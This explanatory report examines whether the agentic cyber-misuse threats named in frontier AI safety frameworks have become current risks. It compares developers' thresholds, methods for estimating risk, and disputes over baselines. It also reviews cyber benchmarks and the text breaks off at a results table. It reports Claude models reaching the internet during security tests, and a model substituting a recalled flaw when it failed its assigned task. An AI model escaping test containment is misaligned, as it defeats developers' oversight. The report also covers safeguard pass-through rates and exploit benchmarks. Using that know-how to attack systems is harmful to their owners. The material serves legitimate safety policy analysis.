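# Have the agentic misuse threats in frontier AI safety frameworks become current risks?

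## The frameworks and the attacks they anticipated

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer of highly capable AI models names the severe harms those models might make possible, describes the abilities that would enable each harm, and sets out the safeguards it will apply once a model has those abilities. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. Under most of these policies, if a model can do a certain thing, the company must take certain steps before releasing it or training it further. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, recommends this "if-then" structure particularly for risks that have not yet materialised.

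Most of the frameworks cover cyberattacks, and for the first few years the attacks they described were hypothetical. In the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI reported that even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not capable enough to pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity. Seventeen months later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a new model had met the highest cyber threshold in its framework.

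### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its own policy to September of that year, and OpenAI (2023) followed with a beta version on 18 December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve policies include some safeguards on deployment, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and describe the thresholds they use.

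The companies released computer-using agents while they were still drafting their frameworks. These agents are models connected to a terminal (the text window in which programmers type commands), or to a screen, mouse and keyboard, so that they can carry out tasks of many steps. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of a feature that let its model Claude work a computer by receiving screenshots and returning mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, used a web browser in much the same way. Coding agents that run in a terminal followed, with Anthropic's Claude Code in February 2025 and OpenAI's Codex CLI in April. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) recounts that OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, a month after a warning about biological weapons, and rated it High, its second-highest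 risk level.

### From a threat model to a decision

Work on a framework begins with a threat model, which describes who attacks, what they attack, the steps they take, and where an AI model would help them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how analysts build one for cyberattacks. They start from a very bad outcome, often with a historical precedent in mind, such as the destructive NotPetya malware of 2017 or the Morris Worm of 1988. They break the attack into a "kill chain", the sequence of steps an attacker must complete, using existing catalogues of attackers' techniques. They record their assumptions about the attacker's skill, tools and money. Then they look for bottlenecks, the steps that are hardest for the attacker, because a model that helps with those steps changes what the attacker can achieve, while help elsewhere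 may change very little. The Forum also wants developers to revise the threat model as criminals try new methods.

From the threat model the developer derives a threshold. Google DeepMind, in the version of its framework that METR examined, defines its thresholds as the smallest set of abilities a model would need in order to lead to severe harm along one of the paths identified. Other ways of drawing the line exist, and the Frontier Model Forum compares four:

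- A compute threshold counts the computing power that went into training. It is easy to measure and a rough guide to danger at best.
- A risk threshold states how likely or how large a harm the developer will refuse to accept. It addresses the danger directly, but nobody can yet estimate such figures reliably.
- An outcome threshold takes a specific scenario, such as the takeover of a company's network, and rates how far the model advances it. Realistic scenarios are hard to define and to test.
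- A capability threshold describes an ability. Most developers have settled on this kind, since tests can measure abilities more readily than they can measure risk.

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, so it does not show how attackers are using the model or whether a threat is current. A model can cross a threshold before anyone uses it in an attack, and criminals can do considerable damage with models that remain below the threshold.

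Developers then evaluate their models by giving them hacking puzzles, running agents on simulated networks, and sometimes holding trials in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help. They often test a model before adding safeguards, to find the most it can do, and again afterwards. According to the Forum, no single result is likely to settle whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, and the field has not yet worked out which combination of results would.

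If the developer concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, the framework requires safeguards: training the model to refuse, automatic classifiers that block dangerous requests, monitoring of accounts, and limits on who gets access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a recent example of access limits. Anthropic sorts security professionals into three tiers and lifts more of its blocks at each one. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage attack exercises, five times each. The safeguards for ordinary users stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. In the lowest tier, for defensive work, the safeguards stopped 46 attempts at some point and four succeeded. In the middle tier, for licensed attack simulation, they stopped none and the model completed 34. These are the company's own figures, but they illustrate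 how much the danger of a deployed model depends on its access conditions.

The last part is the decision, for which the Forum's 2025 report describes two thresholds applied in sequence. A model crosses an "enabling capability" threshold if it could allow extreme harm when released without further protection. The company then uses an "acceptable deployment" threshold to judge whether the protected model is safe enough to release or to train further. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. A model at OpenAI's High level needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level it also needs them during development, and under the 2025 text the company must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

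These frameworks set a high bar for severity. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reserves "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. A hack of one company's servers, however expensive, falls far below either definition, but it may still be evidence that one of the anticipated routes works.

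Developers also have to choose a baseline to compare the model with. OpenAI tracks a danger only if, among other conditions, the same outcome could not have been achieved with the tools of about 2021. That baseline stays fixed as models improve. The alternative is to measure only what a new model adds to the models already on the market. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a company that uses a fixed baseline may fall behind less careful rivals, while a moving baseline can lead to "risk creep", in which each release seems harmless compared with the one before it.

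### Misuse, and models that act without being asked

Misuse occurs when a person who wants to cause harm gets a model to help, for example by asking it to write malware. It is called agentic misuse when the model takes the actions itself, as when someone sets an agent to break into a hospital's network. An unauthorised model action, by contrast, is a harmful act that an agent takes without any user asking for it. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports such a case. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet and other systems during three security tests, which it attributed to a misconfigured test environment run by a third party.

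The frameworks need the distinction because the remedies differ. Checking a customer's identity or closing an account does not stop an agent that exceeds its task inside the developer's own laboratory. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts by a model to probe the limits of its test environment and blocks them before they run. OpenAI's framework lists safeguards against malicious users separately from safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. For a model at the High cyber level, it requires the safeguards against malicious users before the model is released outside the company, and those against misalignment before it is used on a large scale inside the company.

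The underlying ability is often the same in both cases. A model that can break into a well-defended system without guidance is useful to a criminal and dangerous in a poorly contained test. Several thresholds refer to attacks "without human intervention", which describes how the attack is carried out but not who wanted it.

### What changes when the model can act

A language model produces text, and a computer-using agent is a language model whose text a program carries out. That program is the scaffold, the software that supplies the model with tools, a record of what has happened so far, and a loop. A harmless security exercise shows how the loop runs:

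1. A person types a goal: find out whether a practice server in the laboratory exposes a certain hidden file.
2. The scaffold passes the goal to the model, together with a description of the tools at its disposal, in this case a command line.
3. The model writes a command, for instance one that lists the services running on the server.
4. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the text that the model receives next.
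5. The output reveals an old web server. The model writes a second command, which tries a known weakness of that version, and an error message comes back.
6. The error message shows that the request had the wrong form. The model writes a corrected command, and the loop continues until the file turns up, the budget runs out or a safeguard stops the run.

An agent that works through a graphical interface follows the same loop, but it reads screenshots instead of text output and clicks instead of typing commands.

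A model that only gives advice stops at the third step. The person must then run the command, interpret the output, notice that something has gone wrong and come back with a useful question, and a beginner may well give up at the first error message. The loop takes over this work and also removes a limit on the volume of attacks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an operator's expertise and working hours limit the attacks people conduct with AI assistance, while an autonomous system could run continuously and against many targets at once. Similarly, according to Axios, OpenAI thought in December 2025 that models able to operate for longer on their own were opening the way to brute-force attacks, in which the attacker tries possibilities until one works.

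The loop also makes safeguards harder to design. A request for working ransomware is easy to recognise, but network administrators use the command in step three every day. Whether it is part of an attack depends on whose server it is and what the agent does afterwards.

### The cyber thresholds compared

The Forum's 2026 report collects the cyber thresholds of its six member firms as of January 2026. The OpenAI entry was still accurate in August, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) restated the Critical threshold in the same terms. Eleven days later, however, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version was coming.

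The Anthropic entry is out of date because it reproduces wording from before the company rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, sets out two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research, but none for cyber operations. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes the company's commitments under the same headings in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic does restrict cyber uses of its models, as the tiers of access show, but without a cyber threshold of the older kind.

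In the table, a "zero-day" is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. A "hardened" target is one that its owner has configured to resist attack.

| Developer and level | What the model must be able to do | Main scenario |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove the bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and use of "operationally relevant" flaws | Autonomous attack |
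| OpenAI, Critical | With tools, find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and turn them into working exploits, with no person involved; or plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Autonomous attack |
| Anthropic (before version 3; no such row in version 3.4) | "Significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example through chains of new zero-days, complex malware or large, stealthy intrusions | Both |
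| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Uplift, attacker unspecified |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Take over, automatically and from end to end, a company-sized network that follows best practice, such as full patching and multi-factor login | Autonomous attack |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software and exploit them reliably before defenders can find and patch them | Autonomous attack |
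| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled person "material uplift", beyond public tools and research, in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation | Uplift |
| Microsoft, High | Give "meaningful uplift" to a person of low to medium skill in mounting highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Uplift |
| Microsoft, Critical | Give "meaningful uplift" to a low-skilled person in finding and exploiting major flaws; or enable a well-funded expert to attack hardened targets by new and effective methods | Uplift |

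Two scenarios recur in the frameworks. In one, a model enables people with little training to mount a sophisticated attack. In the other, a model carries out an entire attack without human direction. The Frontier Model Forum describes both as an emerging consensus. The frameworks support this reasonably well for autonomous attacks, but they agree less about novices than the Forum suggests. Only Microsoft's thresholds specify a low-skilled attacker. Amazon's attacker has the equivalent of an undergraduate's knowledge of offensive security, and Google DeepMind's framework and Anthropic's older one don't specify an attacker.

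OpenAI's cyber thresholds do not mention novices either. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High level is vague and depends on "automating", when AI might massively strengthen human attackers well before it automates their work. OpenAI's wording covers removing bottlenecks "including by" automation, so a model could presumably qualify by removing one in some other way. However, its examples all involve automation, and evaluators will tend to test for what the examples describe.

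The Forum concedes that the frameworks generally leave out skilled and well-funded groups, such as those that work for states, although these may be able to do the greatest harm. The second half of Microsoft's Critical level is an exception. The Forum also leaves open whether to measure uplift by the single worst attack or by the sum of many small ones, as when thousands of mediocre attackers each improve slightly and defenders can no longer keep up.

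The thresholds also depend on imprecise terms. Uplift must be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and targets must be "hardened" or follow "best practice". The Forum admits that the industry has no agreed meaning for a significant degree of uplift and only limited consensus on best practice in security, so each developer uses its own judgement. OpenAI's two levels differ partly in whether the target is "reasonably hardened" or "hardened".

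Suppose an agent, given a one-sentence instruction, takes over a fully patched corporate test network with multi-factor login. That result meets Meta's Cyber 1 almost word for word. It would probably meet OpenAI's High, but it would meet Critical only if somebody judged the agent's strategy novel and the network hardened. Under Amazon's framework, the assessment would depend on whether the agent had found valuable new flaws and whether a moderately skilled person could have done as much with public tools. At Google DeepMind, an analyst would have to estimate how much harm such an ability adds in the world. Meta's wording and Amazon's description of its attacker show that frameworks can be drafted more precisely.

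Biological and chemical thresholds follow a similar pattern but include novices more clearly. OpenAI's High level is a model that gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats. Its Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It also covers a model that, once connected to laboratory equipment, completes the whole production cycle without human intervention, which is a fully agentic threat. Anthropic separates non-novel from novel weapons and, for novel ones, asks whether a model could substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Fraud appears only once in the Forum's list, as Meta's Cyber 3, which covers widespread economic damage to individuals or companies through long-form scams at scale.

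The developers wrote these descriptions as conditions that a future model might meet. Models now on sale can run the loop that several of the descriptions depend on. Which of the described ways of causing harm are now possible?

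## What would have to be true for a threat to be current

A model may be able to carry out an attack that still poses little danger today, either because nobody with bad intentions can access the model or because attackers have easier methods. People who call an AI threat "current" may mean that a model passed a test, that criminals have used it, or that somebody has suffered serious harm, and each claim needs different evidence. The table separates five conditions for a threat to be current. The list and its order were created for this report, and no framework or standard uses them.

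| Condition | Evidence that bears on it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: a model can do the harmful task | Hacking exercises, simulated networks, red-teaming (testers who play the attacker) | Whether anyone would use the model this way, and whether a better scaffold would raise the score |
| Access: people who intend harm can reach that model | Tests of safeguards, rules on who may use the model | Whether those people try |
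| Use: they use it for the task | Records of banned accounts, investigations of attacks | How many cases nobody detects, and how much the model helped |
| Added effect: they achieve more than they could have without it | Trials with and without the model, comparisons with the cost and speed of existing tools | Whether the people in the trial resemble real attackers |
| Severity: the harm is as great as the framework describes | Records of losses and casualties, and risk models for attacks that have not happened | How bad the next attack could be |

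Any of these conditions can hold while others fail. A model that never leaves its developer's laboratory may have the capability, but outsiders cannot use it. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to tidy up an email that would have worked anyway gains very little from it. If a gang doubles its income with an AI agent, the harm may still be far below anything in a frontier safety framework. When a company announces that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it has usually addressed only the first condition.

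How much a model adds to a threat depends on who the attacker is. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 post from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, explains that a particular harm becomes feasible for an actor who has enough money, skill, equipment and access, and that a model can add to what the actor already has. A model can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply centrifuges, so its help leaves a novice far from able to cause harm, while a state with its own nuclear industry might gain something useful. A test that checks only the quality of the explanation would miss this difference.

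Developers also use very different thresholds for severity. The Frontier Model Forum defines large-scale economic damage as tens of billions of dollars, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires hundreds of billions. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), xAI's framework sets its threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. A cyberterrorist attack on a power grid that caused $5 billion in damage and killed nobody would meet xAI's threshold but fall well below OpenAI's.

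### Expected harm

*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk over time, defines that risk as the expected magnitude of harm from an AI system's behaviour over a stated period, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability and severity. The risk can change with the available computing power and the conditions of deployment, so it is not a fixed property of the model.

For misuse, the useful quantity is the difference that AI makes:

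added expected harm = (attempts × probability of success × loss per success, with AI) − (the same product without AI)

The number of attempts depends largely on access and use. Capability affects how likely an attempt is to succeed and sometimes how much is lost. The subtraction isolates the added harm. Two cases with invented numbers show how different the same added harm can look.

| Invented case | Attempts a year | Probability of success | Loss per success | Expected harm a year |
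|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common crime, without AI | 100 | 2% | $1 million | $2 million |
| Common crime, with AI | 400 | 3% | $1 million | $12 million |
| Rare severe attack, without AI | 1 | 0.1% | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Rare severe attack, with AI | 1 | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million |

AI adds $10 million a year in the first case and $9 million in the second. For common crime, successful attacks rise from about two a year to about twelve, and victims, insurers and police would soon notice. Most of the increase comes from attempts, which quadruple. The probability of success rises by one percentage point, and a laboratory test of the model could detect at most that rise.

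Even with AI, the rare attack would cause no incident in 99 years out of 100. The chance of ten years in a row without an incident is 90% with AI and 99% without it. An observer who began by thinking both rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 48% chance after ten such years. It would take about 300 years without an incident to rule out the higher rate at the conventional 95% level. A single successful attack, however, would raise the observer's initial estimate from 50% to 91%. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a severe threat remains hypothetical, and analysts have to rely more on tests, trials and risk models.

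*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating any increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the invented cases, the severe attack becomes ten times as likely and the harm from common crime grows sixfold, yet common crime adds slightly more expected harm. But expected harm is a limited measure, because it treats ten thefts of $1 million as equal to a 1% chance of losing $1 billion, and a government or a safety framework may reasonably give more weight to the second.

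*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined twelve companies and found that none published probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios, and only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The frameworks alone therefore don't contain enough information to work out the added harm.

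*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes that analysts first quantify each step of an attack as it would go without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review. They then estimate the same steps with the models and take the difference. This should work best for crimes with a long historical record, because experts have to supply most of the numbers for an attack that has never happened.

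### Capability scores and real-world risk

Much of the research on AI and hacking measures capability. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, by Lukošiūtė and Swanda of Cisco (2025), argues that researchers too often present the results as direct evidence of risk. A risk assessment usually identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and what its consequences will be. A benchmark identifies a hazard and supplies part of the estimate of frequency. The rest depends on whether attackers adopt the attack method being tested. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect them to do so if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets at once, takes little skill or helps them evade defences. The consequences depend on who the attackers are, whether the method makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who could not have attacked before.

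Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords, money or data. The FBI's complaint centre detected no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though language models write fluent messages very cheaply and ChatGPT had been available since November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit body, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a provider of free web domains. If the loss of free domains could reduce phishing so sharply, writing the emails was probably not what limited the criminals. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most susceptible people reply. If so, a test of how convincing a model's emails are measures the wrong skill.

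Jackson and colleagues cite later counts from the same working group, which rose 311%, from 274,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 to 1,130,393 in the second quarter of 2025. But the comparison begins more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so it can't show how much of the rise came from AI. The totals also combine every cause of phishing and don't measure whether the average message became more effective.

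Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested three leading models of the time. They wrote 100 neutrally phrased technical questions that an intruder might ask a chatbot during an attack, based on a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and put each question to each model five times. GPT-4 complied with 99% of the requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 93% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 90%. The answers were correct in 52%, 55% and 33% of cases respectively. Although the safeguards had blocked very few requests, they rated the risk as moderate because this kind of help made known techniques somewhat quicker for people who already had some skill. It did not enable complete novices to carry out whole attacks or allow attacks on a much larger scale.

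That rating is now out of date, because it depended on the limits of those models and on their use as chatbots. Lukošiūtė and Swanda themselves named developments that would raise their concern:

- an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, with much higher accuracy and no safety training
- freely available software that automates the later stages of a ransomware attack
- agents that attackers can use without the skill to build a scaffold

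The last of these has largely happened, since developers now sell coding agents with the scaffold included. Capability is still distinct from risk, but that is no reason to think current models pose moderate risk.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will take up, so researchers should test broadly and treat high scores as an early warning. They concede that their list of factors is incomplete, but reply that researchers with limited time must rank the threats somehow. The objection seems stronger than they allow for safety frameworks, which are supposed to bring in safeguards before attacks begin. A developer that waited for evidence of adoption would act too late. Capability tests suit a framework's purpose, as long as nobody reads a high score as proof that harm is already under way.

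### Combining the evidence in a Bayesian network

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose a way to combine test results, incident data and expert opinion in one estimate. They object that current thresholds are cut-offs that class a model as either dangerous or safe. They would replace the cut-off with a probability calculated with a Bayesian network.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, called nodes, connected by arrows. Each node has a set of possible states whose probabilities add up to one. An arrow from one node to another means that the first influences the second. Nodes with no incoming arrows need starting probabilities. Every other node needs a table of its probabilities for each combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

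The Berkeley proposal illustrates the method with phishing. On the attacker's side, the candidate variables include the realism of the messages, the quality of the targeting, the degree of automation and the volume of attacks. On the defender's side they include email filters, staff training and the speed of response. The final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email. The published diagram is only an illustration, but a smaller version with invented numbers shows how evidence changes the result:

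1. Suppose a new model has a 30% chance of writing at expert level, and the filters miss 20% of phishing emails. Employees open half of the expert-level emails that reach them and a tenth of the ordinary ones. The probability that an employee opens any given phishing email is 20% × (30% × 50% + 70% × 10%), or 4.4%.
2. Testers then run a red-teaming exercise, and the model passes. They believe that an expert-level writer would pass 90% of the time and an ordinary one 30%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model writes at expert level rises from 30% to 27/(27 + 21), or about 56%.
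3. The network carries this change forward, and the probability of an opened email rises to 6.5%.
4. The company installs better filters, which miss only 10%. The probability falls to 3.25%, below the starting point, although the model is as capable as before.

An analyst can also reason backwards from an outcome. With the starting numbers, learning that an employee has opened a phishing email raises the probability that the model writes at expert level from 30% to 68%. The analyst can vary one input at a time to find which ability or defence affects the result most.

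Benchmarks and red-teaming inform the capability nodes, threat intelligence and black-market prices inform the attacker nodes, and historical counts inform the estimate of attack volume. Studies of employees can show how often people fall for the messages. Where data are scarce, experts supply estimates. Analysts can give a confident expert's estimate more weight, as if it rested on a larger sample, and update it as field data arrive.

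The least well-supported numbers in the example are the 90% and 30% that link the test result to the model's true ability. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method yet exists for turning evaluation results into such probabilities. Other inputs may be biased, since security companies can gain business by overstating a threat. The network is also hard to validate, because there is no data set of intolerable outcomes to check it against. Even a precise probability would not settle how much risk society should accept. For now, the method is more useful for exposing assumptions and locating the node on which two analysts disagree than for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

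### The dispute over baselines

Any estimate of added harm also depends on whether the baseline is fixed at a time before modern AI or updated to include the models already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers did not consistently specify which one they used.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a fixed 2021 baseline, but it also allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly,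 to competitors' models. Under Meta's framework, a model reached the critical level only if the harmful scenario would not occur without "this particular model".

A developer controls only its own releases, so there is a case for comparing a model with those already available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. Withholding such a model would inconvenience legitimate users and prevent little harm. Comparing it with no AI at all would overstate the risk it adds, because the comparison would include help that attackers could already get from other products.

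The main objection to this approach is risk creep, in which small increases in risk add up to a large one. In the invented case of the rare attack, ten successive releases could take the yearly probability from 0.1% to 1% if each raised it by about 26%. The first release would add roughly $260,000 to the expected harm and the tenth about $2 million. Each developer could call its own contribution modest, although together the ten releases would add $9 million.

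*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the concept of marginal risk lets developers justify unacceptable risks. One participant replied that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times lower than the total. That does not follow when several developers could cause the same disaster. Suppose each of three developers independently has a 50% chance of causing it. Together they have an 87.5% chance, and if one stops, the other two still have a 75% chance. Each developer can then claim to add only 12.5 percentage points, although its own model carries a 50% risk.

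Defenders of the existing-model baseline can reply that the problem is resetting the baseline without tracking the cumulative increase. A developer can report what its new model adds and still keep a fixed limit on the total. Defenders can also argue that no single company can remove an ability that its rivals still sell, and that limiting the total is a task for governments.

Developers often give too little evidence that the help their model provides is available elsewhere, which is the basis for objecting to a no-AI baseline. Williams and colleagues set out three conditions under which a company could lower its safeguards to a rival's level without increasing the risk of misuse: attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. The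 company would also have to judge the rival's abilities and safeguards from outside, when developers have trouble measuring their own.

They compare the situation to that of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without working at their mine. Some courts would still hold every owner liable.

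A developer can withdraw a closed model from the market, but nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore rejects justifying an open-weight release by comparison with the company's previous one, and calls the practice a "slippery slope". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that if companies also included the models they expect from competitors in such comparisons, each might behave recklessly because it assumed the others would.

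Separating the two questions resolves much of the dispute. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of novices complete a harmful task with a search engine, 30% with last year's models and 33% with a new one. AI has added 23 percentage points in total, which bears on whether the threat is current. The new model accounts for three of those points, which matters for the decision to release it. If a company publishes only the smaller figure, it conceals most of the change. Critics who cite only the larger one exaggerate what withholding the new model would achieve. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* asks developers to state which baseline they use and to prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A trial can produce both figures by adding just one group of participants who use last year's models.

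## Tests of what agents can do in cyberattacks

Evaluators measure the hacking ability of AI agents with tests that range from short puzzles to attacks on real products. Each puzzle contains one weakness for the agent to find. In harder tests, the agent must turn known flaws into working attacks or take over a simulated company network. In the most realistic tests, the agent looks for unknown flaws in widely used software while experts supervise it.

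### Isolated puzzles

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, behind a security weakness, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, sorts its exercises into four levels of difficulty, the highest meant for experts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at the expert exercises. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

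OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well a few weeks later. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reports that it averaged 71.4% on AISI's hardest tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. That gap is too small to rank the models. The two figures for Mythos Preview presumably come from slightly different sets of tasks. GPT-5.5 finished one task in under eleven minutes that AISI thought might take a human expert about 12 hours.

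These exercises test one skill at a time. Each is also guaranteed to contain a weakness, whereas an intruder in a real network may spend days on a system that has none. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) adds that they are too simple for advanced models and poorly represent defenders' monitoring. OpenAI has retired the capture-the-flag exercises it used to assess the High threshold because its models now solve nearly all of them.

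### How fast the length of tasks is growing

AISI also uses its puzzles to estimate the pace of progress. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. That length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length models could complete at this rate was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends, and that it is unclear whether a faster trend has begun.

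The pace does not depend much on the choice of models. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and METR's results for software tasks imply 4.2 months. The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the others. Only six tasks last eight hours or more, and the longest lasts 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the suite can no longer show where such a model begins to fail.

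The figures also understate what the models can do. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) so that it can compare newer models with older ones. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a task length. The doubling times are good evidence of rapid improvement on self-contained puzzles, but they cannot show when a model will be able to break into a defended network.

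### Building exploits for known flaws

An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to do something the owner has not permitted. Benchmarks for building exploits are more realistic than puzzles because they use real flaws in real programs, but most give the agent a lot of help.

ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the agent receives the source code, a description of each flaw and its fix, but no example of an attack. An automatic grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. OpenAI gives the model five attempts at each flaw and awards full marks if any attempt reaches the last stage.

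GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level in September 2026, scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning setting. The scoring is generous, since a model that succeeds in half of its attempts at a flaw would get full marks for it 97% of the time. OpenAI also suspects that some of the flaws were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that to complete the task.

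OpenAI therefore assembled a replacement set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra took control of the program far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws. Memorisation is unlikely to explain those two, so the replacement set is better evidence than the perfect score. OpenAI notes that these results reflect the access it gives through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive work, not Astra's default settings.

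Three other benchmarks in the system card test related abilities:

- ExploitGym has 869 challenges, including 186 in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. It gives no credit for partial progress, and a second AI agent checks that the model used the intended flaw. Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol.
- SRE-Bench asks the model to work out how a program functions without its source code. Its 262 items come from 19 privately written programs, which reduces the risk of contamination. With four attempts at each, Astra solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 68.7%.
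- Sandbox Bench has 22 targets modelled on components of OpenAI's own systems, and all but one of the flaws were unknown to the software's makers. Astra succeeded on 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

Sandbox Bench comes closest to the wording of the thresholds, because the agent has to find the flaw as well as exploit it. But its targets are only the first of several layers of protection, and OpenAI does not rely on them for its security. In all of these benchmarks, the agent works on one program in isolation and does not have to navigate an unfamiliar network or avoid detection.

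### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent must complete a long series of steps that depend on one another. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first exploration to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, includes the kind of equipment that controls industrial machinery. In December 2026, AISI published results from a third, much harder range, Zero Energy.

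| Range | Model and date of the result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
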